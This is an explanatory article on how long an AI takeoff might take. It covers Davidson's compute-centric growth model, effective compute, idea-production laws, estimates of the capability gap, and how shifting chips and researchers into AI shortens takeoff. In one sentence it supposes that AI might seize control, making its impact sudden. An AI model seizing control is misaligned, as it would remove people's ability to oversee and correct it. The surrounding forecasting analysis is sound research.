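# How long an AI takeoff would take: growth models and the reallocation of research effort

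## What takeoff duration measures and how a growth model yields one

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from useful to far more capable than people. Takeoff duration is the length of that period, measured as the calendar time between two stated levels of AI capability. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to calculate it with models from growth economics, and their estimates range from a few months to well over a decade.

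One model can produce that whole range. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson ran a simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible. He measured takeoff from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive work to when it could automate all of it. Takeoff lasted less than 2.9 years in half the runs, less than 0.8 years in a tenth of them, and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

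Nobody knows how much harder it is to build the AI that marks the end of a takeoff than the one that marks its start, how fast money, chips and people would move into the work, or how much of AI research AI systems could take over during the takeoff. Forecasters also define the start and end differently, so some of their disagreement comes from their definitions rather than their models.

The underlying idea goes back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, still uses the term for the rapid rise in capabilities that might follow once AI systems can build better AI systems. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the question as one about returns,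 meaning how much more intelligence a system gets by investing the intelligence it already has in its own improvement. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expressed the speed of takeoff as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. The models that appeared from 2023 onwards assign numbers to both quantities.

### Where the clock starts and stops

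In Davidson's end points, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a leak but not fitting the pipe. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary adjustments and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run the number of AI copies needed to replace everyone now doing it.

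He concedes that the 20% mark is fairly arbitrary. A 5% mark would be too low because a single success, such as self-driving cars, might reach it, and 50% would be too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. He roughly estimates that at 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

Changing the start and end points changes the estimate a good deal. When Davidson counts only tasks in software and hardware research, rather than the whole economy, the median rises from 2.9 years to 4.3. He thinks AI research is probably easier to automate than the economy at large, so AI would already have taken over more than a fifth of its own development by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. Progress would therefore already be fast at the start of the economy-wide measurement. Bostrom measures a later period, from human-level AI, where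 Davidson's measurement ends, to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess for that period is under a year, which is consistent with his estimate of about three years because the two cover different periods.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering at an AI company, to superintelligence. That endpoint is well beyond Davidson's. The starting point has no obvious place on his scale, because software engineering at one company is a small part of the economy's cognitive work but a large part of an AI laboratory's.

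In a software intelligence explosion, AI accelerates progress by improving its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Some studies of this scenario estimate how many years of progress at the recent pace would occur within a set period, such as one year, rather than how long AI would take to reach a particular capability. Converting that figure into a takeoff duration requires an estimate of how many years of progress at the recent pace separate the two capabilities of interest.

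These definitions are easy to mix up. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, describes Davidson's model as estimating the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. A paragraph later, it says the period runs from AI that marginally speeds up research to AI that can replace researchers. Neither is Davidson's main measure, and applying his three-year figure to the first definition would overstate his estimate of that period at least threefold.

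### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

These durations all measure what AI could do. Davidson calls this capability takeoff and separates it from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI changes the world outside the laboratory. In his summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects roughly three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, but roughly ten years for actual deployment to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms facing replacement would resist, and people would be slow to hand over important decisions. The forecast assumes that AI does what its developers intend. If AI instead seized control, its impact could be far more sudden than the rise in its capability.

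The usual yardstick for impact comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed in 2018 that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times anything in modern records, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. The important feature of a slow takeoff is the warning it gives, since the world would spend some years visibly growing at an unheard-of rate before the most extreme phase began.

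AI Impacts, a research group, searched the historical record for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found such jumps only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the first such jump in about five thousand years, though estimates of prehistoric output are unreliable. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* compares each doubling of world output with the one before. Since 1913 no doubling has taken less than half as long as the previous one, while in the period leading up to 1913 each took between a third and a half as long.

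Economic output is a poor guide to capability, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to using it as a proxy for takeoff, and Davidson similarly grants that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* adds that steady technical progress can look abrupt in the output figures. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. The first one-year doubling begins a few weeks into the third year, with no four-year doubling before it. By Christiano's test, this takeoff would be fast, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate.

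The opposite mismatch can happen too. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical equipment and technology stayed fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. For these reasons he trusts his capability forecasts more than his economic ones, though he admits that capability is much harder to measure.

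### Effective compute

To calculate a takeoff's duration, a modeller needs to place the starting and finishing AI systems on the same scale. These models all use effective compute, which is the number of computing operations used to train a system multiplied by how much more efficient its algorithms are than those of a base year.

Suppose a developer trains one system in 2020 and another in 2025. It spends five times as much on the second, using chips that perform twice as many operations per dollar and algorithms that need a tenth as many operations to reach the same result. The second training run uses 5 × 2 = 10 times as many operations as the first, but its effective compute is 5 × 2 × 10 = 100 times as large, a difference of two orders of magnitude. Training the second system with 2020 algorithms would have taken 100 times as many operations as the first run.

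Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add, and dividing the natural logarithm of the effective compute gap by the combined rate gives a duration. In an example from Davidson's report, a weaker AI would take 10^30 operations to train with 2020 algorithms and a stronger one 10^36, so the gap is a factor of a million. Spending grows at 30% a year, operations per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. The combined rate is 110% a year, compounded continuously, so a millionfold increase takes 12.6 years. These numbers are illustrative; his best guess for the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them is a factor of 10,000.

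The scale makes the large assumption that some amount of computing would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that every later idea only reduces the amount needed. It cannot represent an AI that depended on a discovery for which no amount of computing could substitute. It also does not include training data as a separate ingredient. Sarma and colleagues point out that no outsider has systematically replicated or stress-tested Davidson's model.

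### The growth law

In the worked case the growth rates are constant. In a takeoff they would not be, and the models need a rule for how fast technology improves when more or less research goes into it. They nearly all use the same one. The pace of progress rises with research effort and falls as earlier discoveries use up the easy improvements. In symbols:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

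Here *A* is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and the left-hand side is its proportional rate of growth. *R* is research effort, and θ is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ sets the parallel-work penalty. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ = 0.6, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, the thousandth doubling of efficiency would take no more effort than the first.

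The law comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 paper *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Growth models of the time, following Paul Romer, in effect set β to zero, which implied that doubling the number of researchers would permanently raise an economy's growth rate. But industrial countries had greatly increased their research without growing persistently faster. Jones changed the model to fit this evidence by setting β above zero, so that a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress, and steady progress requires research effort that keeps growing.

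Computer chips illustrate the law. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but that by the end each doubling took 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s. That implies a β of roughly 0.2 if λ is 1. Each doubling then raises the effort needed for the next by about 15%, which compounds over some twenty doublings to a factor of about 16, close to the reported 18. β is higher elsewhere. It is about 3 for the American economy as a whole, so each doubling of productivity takes eight times the research effort of the last, and around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

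It is harder to establish whether the law describes AI software equally well. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call it the "Jones law of motion" and test it on software, including computer chess. Research effort is hard to measure there, because it could include only the people at the leading chess-engine projects or everyone who works on game-playing programs. A count of researchers also misses the computing power that their experiments use. A measure of effort should at least explain the record of progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect, and Erdil and colleagues find that the available measures frequently fail this test. These failures don't show that research achieves nothing, but the data are too thin to pin the exponents down, so anyone who puts λ and β into a takeoff model is relying partly on judgement. Their ratio, λ/β, is the returns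 to research, *r*, and much of the later argument depends on its value.

### Three ways for research effort to rise

Given values for the exponents, the duration depends on how *R* changes. *R* can grow because the total supply of people or chips grows, because existing money, chips or people move into AI research from other uses (reallocation), or because AI systems do research that people did before.

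These have very different effects over time. Take a technology that is doubling in efficiency once a year, and set both λ and β to 1. The law then gives these times for the first tenfold improvement and for the next:

| What happens to research effort | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 13 years | 130 years |
| Total supply grows 25% a year | 6.1 years | 9.6 years |
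| Reallocation quadruples it at once, then it stays fixed | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| AI does all the research, and effort rises in step with efficiency | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |

Reallocation gives the fastest start here, but its effect fades because research effort quadruples only once while ideas keep getting harder to find. A parallel-work penalty weakens the effect further. With λ at 0.6, quadrupling the effort multiplies the pace by only 2.3, and the first tenfold gain takes 5.7 years.

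Jones sees the same pattern in American economic history, with reallocation mattering more than supply. He roughly estimates that the rising share of people who work in research has added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth since the 1950s, while population growth has added 0.3. That share can't rise above 100%, and he expects growth to slow when it levels out. AI developers face a similar limit, because they can devote a larger fraction of the world's chips to their biggest training run only until that fraction reaches some practical maximum. In Davidson's model, increasing this fraction is one of the main drivers of a takeoff that lasts less than a year.

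Automation can keep increasing research effort because it doesn't draw on a fixed share of resources. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who improve the software again, so *R* comes to depend on *A*. The last row of the table shows the borderline case, in which the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each tenfold gain would take less time than the one before if β were slightly below 1, and more time if it were slightly above 1.

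## The distance to cover and the speed of covering it

Davidson's simplest estimate of a takeoff's duration divides the effective compute gap by the speed at which the largest training runs cross it:

$$\text{duration} = \frac{\text{effective compute gap}}{g_{\text{spending}} + g_{\text{hardware}} + g_{\text{software}}}$$

The denominator is the combined growth rate of effective compute, with hardware measured in operations per dollar. If the gap is in orders of magnitude, the rate must be in orders of magnitude per year. Dividing a continuously compounded rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, makes that conversion. The 110% a year in Davidson's millionfold example becomes 0.478 orders of magnitude a year, and 6 ÷ 0.478 gives the same 12.6 years.

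Davidson built the formula on Bio Anchors, an earlier report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would reach human level, partly by comparing machine learning with biological brains. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's best guess was that spending, hardware and software would each double about every two and a half years. Each would grow 28% a year, for a combined 84%, or 0.36 orders of magnitude. At that rate, Davidson's best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 years to cross. Once a single training run cost 1% of American output, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. The combined rate would then drop to 59%, and the same gap would take 15 years.

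Actual growth has been much faster. By early 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had measured training compute growing four- to fivefold a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, so effective compute was rising about twelvefold a year. At that rate, growing by four orders of magnitude takes 3.7 years. This calculation leaves out any contribution from AI to its own development and any surge of spending once AI proves valuable, either of which would shorten the time.

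### Evidence for the size of the gap

The gap runs from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. Davidson ranks it second among the inputs that are both important and uncertain, after the training requirement for human-level AI. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because nobody has yet trained AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, so he considered eight kinds of indirect evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

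| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed for human-level AI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Spread in difficulty between tasks | About 5, with 8 plausible | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than the other evidence suggests | 4 |
| What AI could do in 2022 | Limits how early the start can come | 3 |
| Progress within a single field | About 5 | 3 |
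| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3, with 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Brain size among animals | About 3, with 1 plausible | 2 |
| Length of the training horizon | More than 5 | 2 |

The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 operations, and Davidson's median guess for human-level AI was 10^36 with the algorithms of 2020, so the gap could be no more than about 12 orders of magnitude. He also thought the AI of 2022 was nowhere near performing a fifth of all cognitive work. He expected that to take at least 10^27 operations, and probably 10^28, which lowers the limit to eight or nine orders of magnitude.

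To estimate the spread between tasks, Davidson used Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how OpenAI's GPT language models would improve on a set of benchmarks. The models would pass 90% on the easiest benchmark with four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than on the hardest. Davidson cut this gap to three orders of magnitude, partly because newer training methods get more out of each extra operation, and then added two because jobs vary far more than benchmarks do. Researchers had picked those benchmarks partly because their difficulty suited existing models, which narrows the range.

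A comparison between two AI systems supports the same conclusion. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the computer game StarCraft, is about the same size as GPT-1 but took some 10,000 times as many operations to train. If language models can do some jobs but other jobs need a system that learns as AlphaStar did, that difference alone could separate the training computation the two groups require by four orders of magnitude.

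AlphaStar's extra training compute was probably due in part to its longer training horizon, which is roughly the amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a change has improved its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback immediately, while one that runs a business might wait a year. Moving from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon would multiply the training requirement by about 30 million, the number of seconds in a year, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson expects the real difference to be smaller, and he gives this evidence little weight because he isn't sure the concept of a training horizon is useful.

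Progress within one field gives lower numbers. GPT-3 took about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more such jumps would take AI from a fifth of language tasks to all of them. He lowered the resulting five orders of magnitude to four, again to allow for better training methods. In the board game Go, about 2,800 Elo rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training raised AlphaGo's rating by 300 to 700 points. Crossing the human range would then take four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. It would take only 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude if the range started just below professional standard, where people begin to earn money from playing. He still put the overall figure at about five, since it is much easier to cover the human range in one game than in every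 kind of paid work.

Evidence from brains suggests the smallest gaps. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. If chimps could not do a fifth of human cognitive work even after evolution had selected them for it, a threefold increase in size might be enough to cross the whole gap. Bigger models also need more training data, so the number of training operations rises with roughly the square of model size, and a model three times as large needs about ten times as many operations. If the human brain also has better "software", the estimate rises to as much as two orders of magnitude. Rat brains are about a hundred times smaller than ours. If rats could have been bred to do a fifth of the work, the estimate would be four to six orders of magnitude, but Davidson finds the chimp comparison more plausible.

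Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size equals about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add some 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. By the same square rule, a model ten times as large takes 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. This estimate extrapolates from people whose brains differ modestly in size to a tenfold difference that no human population contains.

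Automating part of a job is often harder than it looks, which is another reason to expect a small gap. Someone who gives a presentation has to research, plan, write, check and deliver it. An AI that can write from a well-formatted plan saves little time if a person has to prepare the plan for it. Davidson imagines 100 small tasks, of which each job needs 90, and supposes that AI is no help with a job until it can do 80 of the 90. AI would then become useful in nearly every job at about the same time, shortly before it could do all of them completely. Firms usually get round such problems by reorganising work over decades, but under his definition of a task that AI can "readily" perform, they have only a year.

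The weighted average of the five numerical estimates in the table is 4.2 orders of magnitude, counting "more than 5" as 5. Davidson based his best guess of about four partly on a similar average, and he would not be surprised by one or by eight. The weights and several of the estimates are his own judgements.

### Whether one scale fits every ability

The brain comparisons give a gap of two or three orders of magnitude and the comparisons between tasks give about five, largely because the brain comparisons assume that intelligence is one-dimensional, so that a mind that can do a hard task can do every easier one. Davidson warns in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that most of the evidence for a small gap depends on this assumption. Pocket calculators are a counterexample because they can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do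 in their head, but cannot do most of the easier things that person can.

AI has an advantage over people in tasks that reward memory or constant attention, that resemble its training, or whose answers are easier to check than to produce. It might master a fifth of cognitive work this way and still be a long way from mastering the rest. Davidson points out that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that brought them nowhere near automating everything.

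Researchers can now test the assumption against a large record of AI performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, so researchers can compare models that nobody has run on the same benchmarks. The scale is informative only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and to a large extent they do.

The rate of improvement is less uniform. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Yet Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not focused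 on this kind of work in their recent reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

OpenAI's records show the same unevenness between stages of training. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) reads the company's data as showing little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the models improved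 a great deal.

A growth model can count reinforcement learning as another gain in algorithmic efficiency. But if the gain is large for some tasks and small for others, the size of the gap depends on which tasks developers train for. If they concentrate on tasks with checkable answers, AI could reach the 20% mark early and still have a large gap to cover, which would favour the upper half of Davidson's range. Applying the same methods to the remaining tasks later would close part of that gap.

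### How fast effective compute is growing

Training compute is the easier half of the speed to measure. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows the number of operations used to train frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives roughly the same growth rate, 5.2-fold a year.

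Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary much more. The threefold yearly gain comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that covered only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead starts from overall capability and finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, with gains of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute up to that time.

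The highest figures probably overstate progress at the frontier. In the LessWrong discussion of that post, a commenter argued that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could therefore match them with much less compute. The commenter expected that excluding the two models would bring the estimate close to earlier ones.

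Small-scale experiments give a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or just under a doubling each year. However, Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, and they think many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

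This dependence on scale complicates the formula, because the software term may include gains that only appear when training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the efficiency gain appears to be a little over threefold. At the 2025 scale, however, the 2026 algorithms might have matched what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that this bias is small in the figures AI companies calculate for themselves, since they probably compare algorithms every few months, before training runs have grown much.

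Taking fivefold growth in computing and sixfold growth in efficiency as the current rates, effective compute rises thirtyfold a year. The formula then gives these durations:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders a year | Gap of 1 order | Gap of 4 orders | Gap of 8 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, once spending slows | 0.26 | 3.8 years | 15 years | 31 years |
| Bio Anchors, at first | 0.36 | 2.8 years | 11 years | 22 years |
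| Twelvefold (Epoch AI, early 2025) | 1.08 | 0.9 years | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| Fifteenfold (computing 2.5, efficiency 6) | 1.18 | 0.8 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Thirtyfold (computing 5, efficiency 6) | 1.48 | 0.7 years | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |

Switching among the three faster rates changes the estimated length of the takeoff by less than half, while going from one end of the plausible range for the gap to the other changes it eightfold.

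The fifteenfold row shows what might happen if growth in training compute slowed to the pace of chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world's total supply, and that their growth will depend more directly on that total once they hold a much larger share of it. Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because extra time beyond that is unlikely to be worthwhile.

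Even the fifteenfold rate may be too high for that situation, because it assumes that software progress would not slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress. If that is right, the formula's terms are not independent, and a slowdown in computing would also slow software progress.

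Other recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Converting this into growth in effective compute requires knowing how far the loss falls with each tenfold increase in computing, so effective compute is not necessarily growing seven times as fast. The test data was a small amount of code from OpenAI's own codebase. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. AP (2026) reported an independent analysis which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

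Bigger training runs may not explain that speed. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. If newer, better models need less compute than older ones, software contributes more to the speed than the trend in training compute suggests.

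### When full automation needs less training

The gap also depends on how much training full automation requires. AI at the 20% mark must be better than existing systems, which fall short of it, so a lower requirement for full automation leaves a smaller gap. If human-level AI needed only 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms, Davidson's best guess for the gap would be two to three orders of magnitude. If it needed 10^38 or more, he would guess five to six, because a requirement that large would suggest that some tasks need very long training horizons while others do not.

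His probabilities for the length of takeoff shift accordingly. They assume that human-level AI arrives by 2100 and are personal judgements informed by his full model.

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Requirement of about 10^36 operations | Requirement of about 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

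At the other extreme, he found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless the requirement was at least 10^38.

Progress since 2020 gives a rough check on the low end of the range. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. If efficiency rose sixfold every year, it was equivalent to about 4 × 10^30. That is more than 10^30, yet developers have not produced AI that can do every cognitive task, so either the requirement is higher than 10^30 or the sixfold figure overstates the gains over those years. From 4 × 10^30, a requirement of 10^31 is less than one order of magnitude away, and a requirement of 10^36 is more than five.

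A low requirement therefore tends to bring human-level AI sooner and shorten the takeoff. Developers would also reach the 20% mark while their largest training runs still used a small fraction of the world's chips, so they could speed up more by using a larger share.

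## Moving money, chips and people into AI research

The simple formula for a takeoff's duration treats the growth rates of spending, hardware and software as fixed. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a simulation that Epoch AI programmed for him, instead calculates those rates step by step from the resources society puts into each.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* builds its simulation around three production functions, formulas that calculate output from inputs: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines workers, equipment and the effective compute available for running AI systems, and AI contributes more as it can do more of the tasks. At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the fraction of tasks AI can do. It then divides the world's workers, equipment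 and computing among the three activities, calculates how much hardware, software and the economy improve, and starts the next step with the new totals.

That division changes at what Davidson calls "wake-up", when governments, investors and technology companies grasp what advanced AI would be worth. Davidson sets it at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which would add about $3 trillion a year to world output. The resources going into AI grow at roughly their earlier rates until wake-up, and then as fast as supply allows.

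Davidson expects supply to be the limit because the potential gains from AI are so much larger than current investment. When he wrote, the world invested tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while he thought AI short of human level could add tens of trillions to annual output. Nobody could have bought $100 billion of AI chips in 2022, since Nvidia, the main supplier, was selling about $10 billion a year to data centres. Because supply is limited, he tries to count real inputs rather than dollars, so that doubling researchers' salaries without adding researchers does not count as more research effort.

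Davidson doesn't model why anyone would invest. He calls his treatment of investment before and after wake-up "hacky", and he accepts that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to pay for training runs much above $5 billion. Takeoff would then be slower than in his simulation.

### How fast each resource can grow

The table gives Davidson's growth rates. They compound continuously, so a rate of 22% adds 25% over a year and 110% triples the total. The slow and fast values mark the range outside which he would be surprised, except in the second row, where they are cases he finds conceivable.

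| Resource | Earlier growth per year | Slow end | Best guess after wake-up | Fast end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made worldwide | 6–18% | 10% | 22% | 40% |
| Largest training run's share of the world's computing | 150% | 55% | 75–110% | 450% |
| Hardware research | 4–5% | 8% | 17% | 35% |
| Software research | 20% | 15% | 25% | 40% |

Davidson calls these "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For chip production, he averaged growth rates from three analogies. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year at the end of that period. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew 20–45% a year, but partly because existing factories switched to making weapons, and converting factories to make advanced chips is much harder. A chip plant takes two to five years to build, so if the number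 of plants doubled in that time, capacity would grow 14–35% a year.

For hardware research, he looked at earlier crash programmes and fast-growing companies. American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36% a year from a small base. Nvidia's research budget grew 19% a year between 2016 and 2021. Software research was already growing quickly. The number of authors in three branches of machine learning, adjusted for salaries, rose 20–42% a year from 2012 to 2020.

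Davidson's figures for the training run's share are inconsistent. He writes that the share would triple every year, a growth rate of 110%, but his totals use a rate of about 75%, which would only double it.

Davidson also caps each resource. World spending on computing can rise to 10% of world output, about $10 trillion a year. He gets this figure by starting from the 60% of output that now goes to wages, since AI would be doing similar work, and reducing it to allow for the other costs of running AI. The largest training run can use about 10% of the computing that all the world's chips could do in a year, for example by using 30% of them for four months. Given these two limits, a single training run can cost at most 1% of world output. AI systems working on software research can use up to about 20% of the world's computing.

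The ceiling on hardware research spending is less clear. Davidson's full report puts it at 3% of world output, about 35 times what the industry spent in 2022, which leaves room for some 20 years of growth at 17% a year. His summary puts it at 1%, which leaves room for about 15 years. In most simulations, human-level AI arrives before either ceiling on computing spending matters. The limit on the training run's share of chips takes effect much sooner.

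### What a larger share adds

Because a share can't exceed 100%, raising it helps only once. Suppose the gap is *G* orders of magnitude, the share can rise by *S* orders in total, and everything else grows by *g* orders a year. If the share reaches its ceiling before the takeoff ends,

$$\text{duration} = \frac{G - S}{g}$$

If a developer raises the share of the world's chips used in its largest training run from 1% to 30%, the run has 30 times as much computing power, an increase of about 1.5 orders of magnitude. If takeoff requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute, which otherwise grows twelvefold a year (1.08 orders), this increase shortens it from 3.7 years to 2.3. Expanding chip production at 22% a year would take about 15 years to provide the same thirtyfold increase, but it could continue after the share can rise no further.

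The example is generous, because some of the twelvefold growth measured in recent years came from raising the share. Davidson roughly estimates that, before counting any help from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and 0.4 afterwards. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and the share supplies one of them, the other three take about eight years at 0.4 a year.

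The speed at which the share rises does not change that answer, provided the share reaches its ceiling in time. It does so whether it doubles or triples each year, so the inconsistency in Davidson's figures does not affect the answer here. The inconsistency matters more when the gap is small. A gap of two orders of magnitude takes about 2.9 years to cross if the share doubles annually and 2.5 if it triples.

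In Davidson's most abrupt scenario, AI training starts out using only a small share of available chips, and there is only a small gap between the computing needed to train AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. One company might buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and train a model with 100 times as much computing as any before it. If the gap were a factor of 100 or less, that purchase alone could be enough to close it.

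Developers can rule this out by enlarging their training runs before AI reaches the 20% mark, which would leave them little room to expand during the takeoff. Davidson doesn't conclude that they should, because bigger runs would also bring human-level AI sooner and leave less time for safety work. In 2022 he estimated that the largest run could grow by three to four orders of magnitude just by using a larger share of the world's computing. He expected spending on the largest run to rise 400-fold by 2030, to about $4 billion, while the world's computing grew fivefold, leaving one to two orders of magnitude of that growth still possible.

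The 10% ceiling is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* assumes that a company could gather 10–40% of the available chips, or of the data-centre power if the training run is spread over several sites, and use them for two to nine months. That amounts to between 2% and 30% of capacity over a full year. The two limits aren't strictly comparable, because Davidson counts all graphics chips and Epoch AI counts the supply available for AI. Still, tripling his ceiling to 30% would add only about half an order of magnitude.

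### Why extra researchers help more slowly

Giving a training run a larger share of chips increases its effective compute immediately. Adding researchers speeds up progress, and the benefit accumulates over time.

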